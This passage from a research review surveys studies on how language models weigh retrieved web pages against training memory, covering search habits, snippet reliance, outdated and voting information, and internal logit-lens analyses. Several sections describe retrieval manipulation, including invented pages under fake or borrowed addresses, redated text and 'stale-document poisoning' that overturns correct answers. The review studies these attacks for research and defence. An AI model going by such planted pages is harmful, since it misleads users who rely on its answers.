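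A model may also adopt a false statement without believing it. If a user writes that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland, it is reasonable to think the user wants an answer based on that statement. Claude's response to instructions supports this reading. It adopted a lone false sentence 99% of the time, but only 8% of the time when told to use its own knowledge, so reading the sentence had not erased the memory.

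The usual scoring doesn't distinguish an answer that attributes a claim to the page from one that states it as fact. Jeripity Venkata's program searched each answer for one name or the other, so "According to the document, London" would count the same as "London". Sutradhar and Roger scored the two kinds of answer separately. Before they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, when its answers followed a false fact in the prompt, they almost always named the prompt as the source. The difference matters a lot for news, because a reader who sees the source can check it.

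### What carries over to news

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tests models on a real change, Vietnam's administrative reform of July 1, 2025. The reform reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts and merged most of its wards, the smallest administrative units. Phan and Nguyen wrote 7,995 questions from official tables, such as which province a ward now belongs to. Seven small models with no knowledge of the reform answered at most 1% of questions correctly from memory when both the ward and its province had changed.

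With a passage from after the reform, these models answered 71% to 98% of a mixed set of 1,262 questions correctly and gave the outdated answer 2% to 19% of the time. So even small models usually accept a true update when it is written plainly on a page. Real pages would probably be harder, because most of the passages were short texts generated from the official tables. When the models received passages from before and after the reform together, the share of outdated answers rose to between 14% and 30%.

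Five stronger models, including GPT-6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave outdated answers less than 1% of the time with the new passage alone. This is weaker evidence of how models handle news, because these models had learned of the reform in training and the passage agreed with part of their memory. Of 20 models that had learned of the reform, 14 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to plain questions about old addresses. Adding a date to the question raised that share to as much as 100% for some of them. A model's first answer without a document therefore reflects only part of what it has learned, so researchers who use that answer to identify conflicts may mistake a conflict with part of the model's memory for a conflict with all of it.

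Models also respond differently to real pages than to artificial ones. Augenstein describes a later study by her group that used pages retrieved from the web to check claims. Conflicts with memory were rarer than in artificial tests, and models rejected the text less often. Pages published after the claim had a strong influence, and so did fact-checking pages, probably because they state their conclusions directly. Models used long pages less faithfully. A page's date is useful evidence, but a direct style is easy for a fraudster to imitate.

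An invented conflict usually states the new answer in the same form as the old one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that real updates rarely say what they replace. An article might quote "Tom Reyes, the company's chief executive" without mentioning Berg, so the model has to infer that she no longer holds the job. In that study, researchers changed a made-up fact partway through a model's training. The model then gave the new answer when asked, but still confirmed the old one if a question suggested it. Because the study changed the model's weights, it doesn't show what happens when a model only reads a page, but an article that never mentions Berg could cause the same confusion.

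Much news, such as a report of an earthquake last month, contradicts nothing the model has learned. Sutradhar and Roger put invented facts dated after the cutoff in a separate group because the model has no existing belief about them to overcome. We can therefore learn little about how models treat such reports from experiments on films and capitals, where the model already remembers an answer.

The main conflict experiments also leave out signs that a text was written after the model's training cutoff, which seem to have caused trouble in the public denials. A false sentence about a film's director has no late date or other such sign, so it could hardly have prompted Gemini's suspicion that 2026 was a simulation. A model could therefore adopt nearly every false sentence in these experiments and still reject a true article about the capture of a president.

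A model that answers a direct question correctly may still fail to use the new fact elsewhere. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested multi-step reasoning with facts that conflicted with what models had learned. The models sometimes failed to take in the updated facts, and sometimes took them in but reasoned badly from them. For example, a model might correctly name Reyes as chief executive but then, when asked to draft a letter to the head of the company, address it to Berg.

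## Why do models give outdated answers when they can search?

Models with a search tool can still give outdated answers, even though they usually accept what they read. An accurate page can correct an answer only if the model decides to search, the search finds the page, the relevant passage gets into the context, and the model uses it. Recent experiments show roughly how often each of these steps fails.

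### Deciding to search

Models usually search when a question plainly concerns the present. For the August 2026 update of *Look It Up* (2025), Kale tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training cutoffs, such as who currently heads a given company. The models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions but answered only 61% to 71% correctly. Every answer they gave without searching was wrong, but those answers made up only about a fifth to two fifths of each model's errors, so most errors came after a search.

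Kale's questions contained words such as "currently", which make it easier to decide whether to search. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) built 200 questions from news stories of November 2025, and only 58% of them contained a year or a word such as "recent". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98% to 99% of the questions with such a cue and on 77% to 82% of those without one. They searched on only 1% of a second set of questions, which asked about common knowledge. These models can therefore tell the two kinds of question apart fairly well, but they rely partly on wording, even though "Who heads the company?" needs a search as much as "Who currently heads the company?" does.

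Mistral Small, a cheaper model, searched on only 20% of the news questions, although 38 of the 39 answers it gave after searching were correct. When it didn't search, it often chose "not enough information", even though a search would probably have supplied the answer. The prompt may partly explain this, because it included an instruction to search only for real-time information or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini didn't receive that instruction because of a programming error.

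Models also differ widely in how often they search in ordinary use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts from real users to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Instructions explain some of this variation. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those written for GPT-5.3-chat. But GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 169 with o4-mini's instructions, so most of the difference between these two comes from the models themselves.

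Searching did not always improve the answers. Another model scored them out of five for factual accuracy. On the prompts where GPT-5.3-chat had chosen to search, turning search off lowered its average from 3.50 to 2.81. The same change raised Claude's average slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41, perhaps because many of its searches were unnecessary.

### Finding a good source

Two annotators sorted a sample of the failed searches in Kale's test by cause. Depending on the model, poor queries caused 39% to 47% of the failures, and outdated or inadequate sources caused 40% to 53%. In at most 16% of them, the model had found the right information but failed to use it. In one such case, a model was asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place. It found Wikipedia's list of host cities but answered Tokyo, although Paris had hosted the Games since.

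Kale allowed at most two searches, and the second rarely helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 76% of the time when it searched once and 27% of the time when it searched twice, probably because it searched again mainly when the first results were poor.

For comparison, Kale ran a Google search for each question, had the same model summarise the titles and extracts of the top two results, and put the summary in the prompt. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. The search engine, the query and the way the results reached the model all changed at once, so it isn't clear which mattered most. But when the results were good, these models could answer most of the questions without opening a page. Each question needed only one fact. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) covers harder questions, for which a model also has to tell similar entities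 apart and combine evidence from several pages.

Access to search can also make a model overconfident. On 783 questions about older facts, search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 52% to 85%, but it also widened the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy from 10 to 27 percentage points. The other three models became overconfident too. A model's confidence after a search is therefore a poor guide to whether the search worked.

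### Answering from snippets

A prompt dated August 8, 2026 asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, limited to PayPal's website, for pages about Chriss and the company's leadership. It received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an article on the site. The article was out of date, because Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. The query made the mistake more likely because it named Chriss and excluded any newspaper that had reported the change.

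*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) gives this as an example of how models often answer from snippets, the short extracts in search results, without opening any page. To see how this affects answers, the researchers collected 225 facts that had changed after February 16, 2026, the latest cutoff reported by the makers of the tested models. Each fact had an outdated value and a current one, which a program took from sources such as Wikipedia, company filings and official drug labels. Each prompt stated the date and asked the model either to give the value or to check a claim.

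In the first experiment, Luna used OpenAI's own search tool. It searched in all 1,747 trials and received an average of 23 results per search, but in 53.6% of the trials it opened no page. Even so, it correctly answered 93.5% of the plain questions, excluding those it declined to answer. This is far better than the models did in Kale's test, though the models and questions were different and Kale's questions did not include a date.

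A live search engine can return different results each time, which makes it hard to compare models. For the second experiment, Walters and colleagues saved ten search results for each of 223 facts and gave every model the same ten, whatever query it wrote. They tested Luna and five open models, one of which they ran both with and without reasoning. They added a page with the current value wherever the original search had missed it, so every set of results included one.

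The share of trials in which a model opened no page ranged from 2.6% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Luna opened no page in 9.9% of trials, compared with 53.6% in the first experiment, so how much a model reads depends on the search tool as well as the model.

Models gave outdated answers 6.4% of the time when they relied on search snippets alone, 1.7% when they opened a page without citing it, and 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. Part of this gap may come from differences between the models, since Qwen3-8B opened the fewest pages and was also the least accurate. Most prompts required a fixed answer format, and the rates might have been higher without it.

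Whether a snippet is enough depends heavily on the subject. The table shows how often the original search results included at least one snippet with the current value, and how often they included at least one with the outdated value.

| What changed | Number of facts | Current value in a snippet | Outdated value in a snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| An athlete's club | 47 | 72% | 70% |
| Whether a person is alive | 43 | 91% | 53% |
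| Company revenue, share listings and ticker symbols | 50 | 90% | 44% |
| A company's senior officers | 13 | 69% | 62% |
| A chemical's cancer classification | 8 | 50% | 13% |
| A clause in a drug label | 62 | 8% | 0% |

A model nearly always has to open the page to answer a question about a drug label, because the new clause is deep inside a long document. Search snippets about an athlete's club often contain both the old club and the new one, and a model that reads only the snippets has to choose between them. When the open models answered sports questions from snippets alone, 20.2% of the answers were outdated, compared with only one of the 48 answers that cited an opened page. The first line of a player's Wikipedia page usually gives the current club, so opening the page would have answered most of these questions.

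When a question asked for sources, the cited page contradicted the model's answer in 27 of 33 citations if the answer was outdated, and in 6 of 694 if it was current. A user could therefore have caught most of these outdated answers by following the link. The PayPal error was harder to catch because the cited article was also out of date.

### Putting the page in the prompt

The link between reading and accuracy doesn't prove that reading a page prevents errors, because models may open pages more often for easy questions. Walters and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test with 50 athletes who had changed clubs in 2026. They asked three models to check a claim that named the athlete's former club. The models had no evidence, a list of ten search results they could open, or the athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt. The table shows how often each model accepted the outdated claim. The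 totals vary because some replies were empty.

| What the model had | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Ten search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The player's page | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma and gpt-oss-20b made almost no errors when the page was in the prompt. In its 14 failures with the search results, Gemma never opened a page, so those failures came from not reading. Even with the page in the prompt, Qwen3-8B accepted the old club in 8 of 49 cases.

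Qwen3-8B also accepted the outdated claim far more often with search results than with no evidence. One reason may be that it declined to give a verdict more often when it had no evidence. Another is that the search results often named the old club. An outdated answer can therefore come from an old page that the search found, as well as from the model's memory.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) found that models also leave useful pages unopened on harder questions. It tested two open models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, on questions that require linking facts from several documents and that the model had already answered wrongly from memory. Even when the top result of the first search contained the answer, the models opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of trials. Putting the decisive passage in the prompt raised accuracy by 51 percentage points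 for Qwen3.5 and 22 points for Nemotron, compared with a passage that did not settle the question. Nemotron gained less partly because, in 19 of 51 trials, it kept searching until it reached its limit and gave no answer, despite having the decisive passage from the start.

When each search returned 20 results instead of 5, the two models found 8.6 percentage points more of the documents containing the answer, but their accuracy barely changed.

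Pagadala and colleagues also tested whether an earlier wrong answer makes a correction less effective, a question that Jeripity Venkata's experiment left open. They gave four models passages containing the right answer, with or without the model's own wrong answer earlier in the conversation. A confident earlier answer made little difference for three of the models, changing accuracy by at most about two points. The fourth, Nemotron, fell from 73% accuracy to 57%, and to 40% when the user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation.

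A long page can also put a lot of text between the question and the model's answer. Walters and colleagues re-ran 157 failed attempts at finding the one outdated line in a short list of facts, this time repeating the question after each page the model opened. This corrected 41 of them, or 26%. Some of those 41 might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and the test did not include attempts that had been right the first time.

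### What happens inside the model

When a model has the right page and still gives the old answer, researchers can look inside the model to find out why. Early work looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked for the capital. In the later layers, they found "memory heads", which helped the model recall Paris, and "context heads", which helped it copy Rome. Across eight models, switching off some heads raised the average share of answers from memory from 50% to 94%, while switching off others raised the share from the supplied text from 50% to 89%.

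This suggested that a developer could adjust a model's trust in what it reads by turning a few parts up or down. But a head's effect seems to depend on the text the model is reading. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) ranked the heads in a small Gemma model by their effect when the false claim was a single sentence. When the claim came in a coherent paragraph, two of the top four had the opposite effect. Changes to several heads could also cancel out. Switching off the three most useful heads raised the probability of the true answer from 3% to 24%, but switching off ten raised it to only 14%.

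Walters and colleagues used a different method, the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model normally converts only the numbers from its last layer into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, so researchers can see which answers' scores are rising partway through the calculation. The team also used a newer variant, the Jacobian lens.

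The researchers wrote two prompts for each of a set of athletes who had changed clubs. Both prompts contained a list of facts that named the old club, such as "Anthony Gordon plays for Newcastle United", and asked which club the athlete plays for. The second prompt also included the athlete's current Wikipedia page, which named the new club (Barcelona, in Gordon's case). They then compared the two clubs' scores at each layer of the model, just before it named a club.

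When Qwen3-8B answered correctly, the new club took the lead in the upper layers and kept it. When it answered incorrectly, the new club led at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. gpt-oss-20b showed the same reversal. In Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

The page still affected Qwen3-8B when the model failed to update its answer, but less than when it succeeded. Averaged over the model's upper layers, adding the page raised the new club's logit-lens score by 9.5 points when the model updated its answer and by 3.4 when it did not. It lowered the old club's score by 7.4 and 2.4 points, respectively.

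These readings don't prove what caused the wrong answers, because the researchers didn't change anything inside the model to see whether its answer would change too. In the second-to-last layer, the club with the higher score matched the model's answer only about 85% of the time. And because both prompts stated the old club, its score may have come from the prompt rather than the model's memory. Fouilhé and colleagues found similarly late timing when they applied the logit lens to false statements about capital cities. The remembered answer and the stated one separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

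### When the weights hold both answers

The facts in Walters and colleagues' experiments changed after the cutoff, so a model generally could not have learned the new value. If a fact changed before the cutoff, a model may have learned both values and still give the old one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) call this parametric temporal conflict in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. By their definition, a model has this conflict if it gives the old answer a higher probability when the question has no date, but gives the new answer a much higher probability when the question includes a suitable date.

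The researchers tested four open base models on 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each change they asked a plain question, such as who heads a given government, and a version that began with "As of" and a date in the new holder's term. They set aside cases in which the model gave the new name too low a probability even with the date, since it might never have learned that name. Of the remaining cases, 4.1% to 10.3% were conflicts, depending on the model. These rates don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use, because the researchers chose only facts that had changed.

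Conflicts were most common for heads of state, with rates from 6.6% to 23.5%. The researchers suggest this may be because years of news about a former president outweigh a shorter period of news about the successor, but they did not test this directly.

Putting a short date, such as "In 2022:", before the plain question recovered the new answer in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. This is partly because the researchers had selected cases in which a differently worded date worked. It is more informative to compare this result with that of an instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact, which recovered only 15% to 42%. Some models also gave more current answers to Phan and Nguyen's questions about Vietnamese provinces when the questions included a date. Naming a date seems to help more than asking for the latest information.

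Unlike Walters and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues also intervened in the models' calculations. They ran a model on the dated question and copied the numbers for its last token, at one layer, into a run on the undated question. At the most effective layer, this changed the preferred answer from the old name to the new one in 72% to 85% of conflicts. The copied numbers were the only difference between the two runs, which is evidence that they caused the change. The effect was strongest in the upper layers, where Walters and colleagues saw the old club overtake the new one. But the two studies' results concern different conflicts, so this result doesn't confirm theirs.

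All these recovery figures come from comparing the probabilities of two names. When the models wrote freely, they often produced a definition or other text instead of a name, and no method reliably made them write the new name. Post-trained models would probably answer more directly, but the researchers didn't include them.

Such conflicts are also hard to detect. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal numbers, and it did little better than chance. A developer could instead add a date to every question about an office-holder. In the tests, this left the answer unchanged in 93% to 98% of cases without a conflict, so it would have few side effects. But the researchers chose dates when they knew the new person was in office, and today's date, which usually falls after the training cutoff, may work less well.

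## How do models choose between retrieved pages that disagree?

A search often returns pages that contradict one another, which is called an inter-context conflict. For example, one page may list an athlete's old club and another the new one. If the fact changed after the training cutoff, the model can't settle the conflict from memory, so it has to judge the pages themselves.

### Four ways a page can mislead

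Hu, Singh and colleagues sort misleading pages into four kinds in their October 2026 study, *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. One example concerns who has won the music award for Album of the Year most often, counting sound engineers as well as performers.

- The page is out of date. An article from before February 2024 has two engineers tied on four wins, which was correct when it appeared.
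- The page answers a slightly different question. An article from 2026 names Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins. This is true, but the question wasn't only about artists.
- The page is old text under a new date. A website republishes the story of the tie in 2026 without changing a word.
- The page is invented. A website credits a third engineer with six wins.

A reader can catch the first kind by looking at the date and the second by rereading the question. The other two are harder to catch because either the date or the claim is false, so the reader has to know something about the website or compare the page with others.

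Pages can also disagree without any of them being wrong. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan et al., 2025) separates disagreements caused by outdated or false pages from differences of opinion and from answers that complement each other. A model should report both views when two critics disagree about a film, but if two pages give different dates for an election, it should try to find out which is right. Models often handled these cases badly, though they did better when prompted to think about the conflict first.

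### Where the wrong answers come from

Hu's team took 144 questions with fast-changing answers from three existing datasets. The largest group, 64 questions, came from SealQA, whose makers had revised each question until leading models consistently failed it. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% of the questions correctly with search and 48.6% without.

The team then wrote a program that traces each wrong answer to a stage of the process. It first checks whether the search returned the pages that contain the answer, or other pages with the same information. If the search returned neither, a language model reads the queries and judges whether they or the search engine caused the failure.

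Next, the program gives the model only the correct pages and asks the question again. If the model still fails, it has misread the evidence. If it succeeds, the program adds back the other pages from the search and asks again. A failure now means those pages distracted the model. The program runs this second test even when the search missed the answer, by supplying the missing pages, so it can assign two causes to one wrong answer. Its results closely matched the judgments of human reviewers.

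Excluding cases where the answer key was at fault, 88.9% of GPT-5.4's failures involved a problem after retrieval and 27.8% involved the queries or the search engine. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction by conflicting pages was the main problem. The samples are small (the percentages are consistent with 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini), but the gap in both models is too large to attribute to chance.

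In Kale's test, by contrast, most failures came from poor queries and sources. The questions were simpler, but the models could search only twice, so they often didn't reach a good page. A model that keeps searching will probably find the right page eventually, but it will also collect more wrong ones.

A model can be less accurate with a poor search tool than with no search at all. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4's built-in search with DuckDuckGo, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, below the 48.6% it scored from memory.

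### What happens as the wrong pages get harder

The team also built fixed sets of pages for the same questions, each including the correct pages. They kept the number and length of the distractors (pages that support a wrong answer) roughly the same across sets and varied only their kind.

With the correct pages alone, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly, Qwen3.8-27B 70.1% and GLM-4.7-Flash 64.2%. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost when it also received distractors.

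| Distractors | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated pages only | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 15.3 | 8.3 | 12.8 |
| The same, plus redated and invented pages | 27.8 | 27.1 | 29.5 |
| The same, with all web addresses hidden | 36.8 | 35.4 | 35.7 |

Models are therefore fairly good at disregarding a page that is visibly outdated. They do much worse when someone has changed the date or made up the claim. For GPT-5.4-mini, neither the position of the correct page nor the number of outdated pages made a significant difference.

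In the hardest condition, the correct answer to some questions might be impossible to identify, because an invented page with no address can look exactly like a real one. Two people checked 30 of the questions and could identify the correct answer to all of them. The researchers accept that other questions may be ambiguous, so the last row may overstate the models' errors.

Models could judge the pages better than their answers suggested. In one variation, a model first discarded pages that seemed irrelevant or unreliable, then answered from the rest. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% with redated and invented pages present, and from 34.0% to 43.1% when the addresses were hidden as well. Ranking the pages by date and relevance instead lowered accuracy slightly, to 40.3% and 33.3%.

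### Dates and web addresses

To find out what models were relying on, Hu and colleagues swapped dates or web addresses between pages without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points when correct pages swapped dates with outdated pages, and by 23.6 points when they swapped web addresses with redated or invented pages. The researchers conclude that models judge evidence more by surface signals than by content.

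This isn't obviously a fault. A web address is evidence, because a fraudster can't easily publish on a national newspaper's site. After the swap, the true claim appeared under a suspicious address and the false one under a respectable one, and a careful person might well have been fooled too. A date is weaker evidence, because a site's owner can type any date, so it is reassuring that models relied more on addresses.

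The false pages also had obviously suspicious addresses, such as totally-real-news.info. Hu's team took this idea from *The SMeL Test* (2025), in which Ahdritz and Kleiman tested whether models ignore untrustworthy sources in their context. No model did so consistently, and larger models were not always better. If models make mistakes even when the address is obviously suspicious, a forger who registers a plausible name for a local newspaper should fool them more often. The results with hidden addresses are probably a better guide to that situation.

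### When the newest page is right

Many people settle a disagreement between pages by trusting the newest one. This works well when the fact has one current value, the pages answer the same question, their dates are accurate, and their authors are honest. In two earlier benchmarks that Hu and colleagues examined, nearly all the wrong pages were older than the correct ones, so a model could have scored well just by picking the page with the latest date.

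Even when every page is honest, how well the rule works depends on how likely the fact is to have changed. Suppose one page says Anna Berg heads a company and a later one says Tom Reyes does. The company changes its chief executive every five years on average. Each page has a 98% chance of naming the right person as of the day it appears. Mistakes are independent, and a mistaken page names someone at random.

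If two pages that disagree are dated a year apart, the newer one is right about 91% of the time. The chance of a change during that year is 18%, so a change is a much more likely explanation than a mistake. If the pages are a week apart, the chance of a change is only 0.4%, so a mistake on one of them is more likely, and the newer page is right only 54% of the time. If the pages disagree about a date of birth, the newer one is right about 50% of the time, so the pages' dates don't help in choosing between them.

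Each of the harder distractors breaks one of the four conditions. A redated page has a false date, and an invented page has a dishonest author. A page that is newer than the correct one but about a slightly different question can be the most damaging to a model that follows the rule, because the model may treat it as an update and discard the right answer as old. Hu's team looked for such pages.

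The rule is also unreliable during breaking news, when a false story can spread for hours before anyone checks it. The company NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. In its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots repeated a false claim or gave no answer 25% of the time in July 2025, down from 40% in June. NewsGuard suggested that June's news had moved faster than the fact-checks the chatbots could find. Once a correction appears, it is usually newer than the false story, so the rule starts to work again.

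A more reliable version of the rule would compare the dates of the facts rather than the dates of the pages. A biography published yesterday may describe a job its subject held in 2024. An article from last spring that gives the date of a new appointment is better evidence, although it is older.

### Outdated pages against a correct memory

A model's weights sometimes hold newer information than the pages it retrieves. A model trained on text up to June 2026 may know that doctors have dropped a treatment, then find a 2019 guideline that recommends it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how often an outdated page like this makes a model give up a correct answer.

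The researchers collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies, each with dated official sources. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a forty-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies. They first asked the model about each reversal without a document and kept the cases it got right. They then added a document based on the old source and counted how many answers became wrong.

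An outdated document overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's when the prompt didn't tell the models to trust it. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Under that instruction, the rate varied by subject, from 17% for one model in software to 91% for another in medicine. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. Knowing the subject well didn't protect a model either, since an outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct answers to medical questions.

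The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. Jeripity Venkata found that models accepted false sentences about films just as readily, but every document in these trials had once been true.

In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. One date fell before the advice was replaced and the other after. Across 50 reversals, changing the date had little effect on the answers. When the researchers added a statement of when the advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model did so in 47 cases when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table.

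Swapping dates did measurable harm in Hu's test, but dates mattered little here because the tasks are different. A model given several dated pages can compare the dates and pick the latest page. When it has only one page, a 2019 date isn't enough reason to reject it, because many guidelines from 2019 are still in force. The model also needs information that this guideline has been replaced. The second version of the prompt supplied that, so the model only had to compare two dates. Large models can clearly do that, but real pages rarely include an expiry date for their advice.

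A search tool can help a little by favouring recent pages and looking for signs that one page has replaced another. When the dates were accurate, this method reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points.

### An old fact beside its correction

Some assistants keep notes between conversations, and these notes also go out of date. If a user moves from Leeds to York, the notes may contain both cities. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using a list of numbered statements. They told the model to use only these statements and, when two conflicted, to treat the one with the higher number as newer. The model therefore didn't have to work out for itself that it should prefer the newer one.

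The researchers asked two models 74 questions and gave them four statements with each question. In one version, the statements were the current fact and three unrelated facts. In the other, the researchers replaced one of the unrelated facts with an outdated version of the current fact. Both models answered every question correctly in the first version. In the second, accuracy fell to 44.6% for a small Qwen2.5 model and 87.8% for a larger Qwen3 model. In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated fact.

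A longer list of search results can lower a model's accuracy even if it contains the right answer. With a history of 455 statements and a simple keyword search, Qwen2.5's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32% as the search returned more statements, although the results included the current fact every time.

The statements were fictional updates to real facts. An early statement might correctly name Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one would name Thomas Kyd. The model had often learned the outdated fact in training, so some of the errors may come from its memory and not from the old statement. Poikarayil and colleagues point out that a test with invented people would separate the two. The first version of the experiment shows that memory alone was not enough to cause the errors, since both models readily answered "Thomas Kyd" when nothing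 in the list contradicted it. The errors seem to require both the old statement and the memory. The same could happen with news, because the chief executive a model remembers is often the one named on old pages.

### False stories on the live web

Researchers who test models on the live web don't control which pages the search returns. Huo describes one such test, on foreign propaganda, in which NPR and NewsGuard used 15 false stories that had appeared since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question, such as whether the event had happened, and a leading question that assumed it had. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access.

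An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met all three conditions about three quarters of the time. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. A search passed if at least one relevant link on the first page didn't repeat the false story, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. The chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the story most of the time.

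One of the chatbots' failures shows how a false page can gain credibility by imitating a real publisher. A video made to look like it came from the French magazine *Le Point* claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine, which had never reported it. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. A model that relies heavily on a publisher's name has to check that the publisher published the story.

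The pages available to retrieve also matter. Claude's unsuccessful answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. NewsGuard also tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims favourable to China in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026). The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributed the gap to differences in the sources and systems behind the answers.

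The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact measured the effect of adding one good page to those a model can retrieve. From February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. They didn't say how many answers they had checked, so we can't calculate an error rate.

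Publishing an article about a fake often helped models correct their answers. Several models had accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight, and all corrected themselves after the article appeared. But two Gemini models kept describing a fake picture of the Earth from a space mission as real. Grok dropped a false quotation from New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then made the outdated claim that he was not the mayor.

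Most of these errors concerned pictures and videos, so they are weaker evidence about how models choose between pages. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves. Google said that Full Fact had used old models through a developer channel, and that Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them on the Gemini website.

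### Voting rules

Chatbots do less well with ordinary practical information that has changed. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*) asked six models with web search about elections in ten US states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. They asked 15 practical questions for each state, about topics such as postal voting and identification, and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims.

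None of the models endorsed more than 4% of the misleading claims in English. But only 71% of the English answers to practical questions were accurate and complete. Another 6% were outdated, 6% were wrong in other ways, and most of the rest left out something a voter would need. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 64% of the time. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20% of answers were outdated, and some of these gave dates from the 2024 election. In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%.

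These figures probably overstate the problem nationwide, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose the states partly for recent changes in their rules. They also asked each question only once. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of question is large, and the retrieved pages may explain it. News reports and fact-checks state plainly that a widely shared lie about voting machines is false, but nobody fact-checks an old registration deadline. The page that misleads the model is often a genuine one from an earlier election or another state, and States United's *AI and Elections* warns voters about these mix-ups.

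A model has to check which election and which state a page is about. A trustworthy web address doesn't help it choose between pages, because the old page and the new one may both be on a government site. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear link between the kinds of source a model cited and the accuracy of its answers.

The problem persisted into the autumn. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a study of seven AI search tools and chatbots by the consultancy Dewey Square Group for a nonprofit. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter.

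Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface, but the nonprofit got comparable results on the website. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late.

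## When should a model accept a claim, flag it or reject it?

After weighing a retrieved claim against what it learned in training, a model can accept the claim and state it as fact, flag it by naming the source and explaining the doubt, or reject it. AI companies have published some rules for this choice, but the rules leave a lot to the model's judgement.

### What developers tell their models

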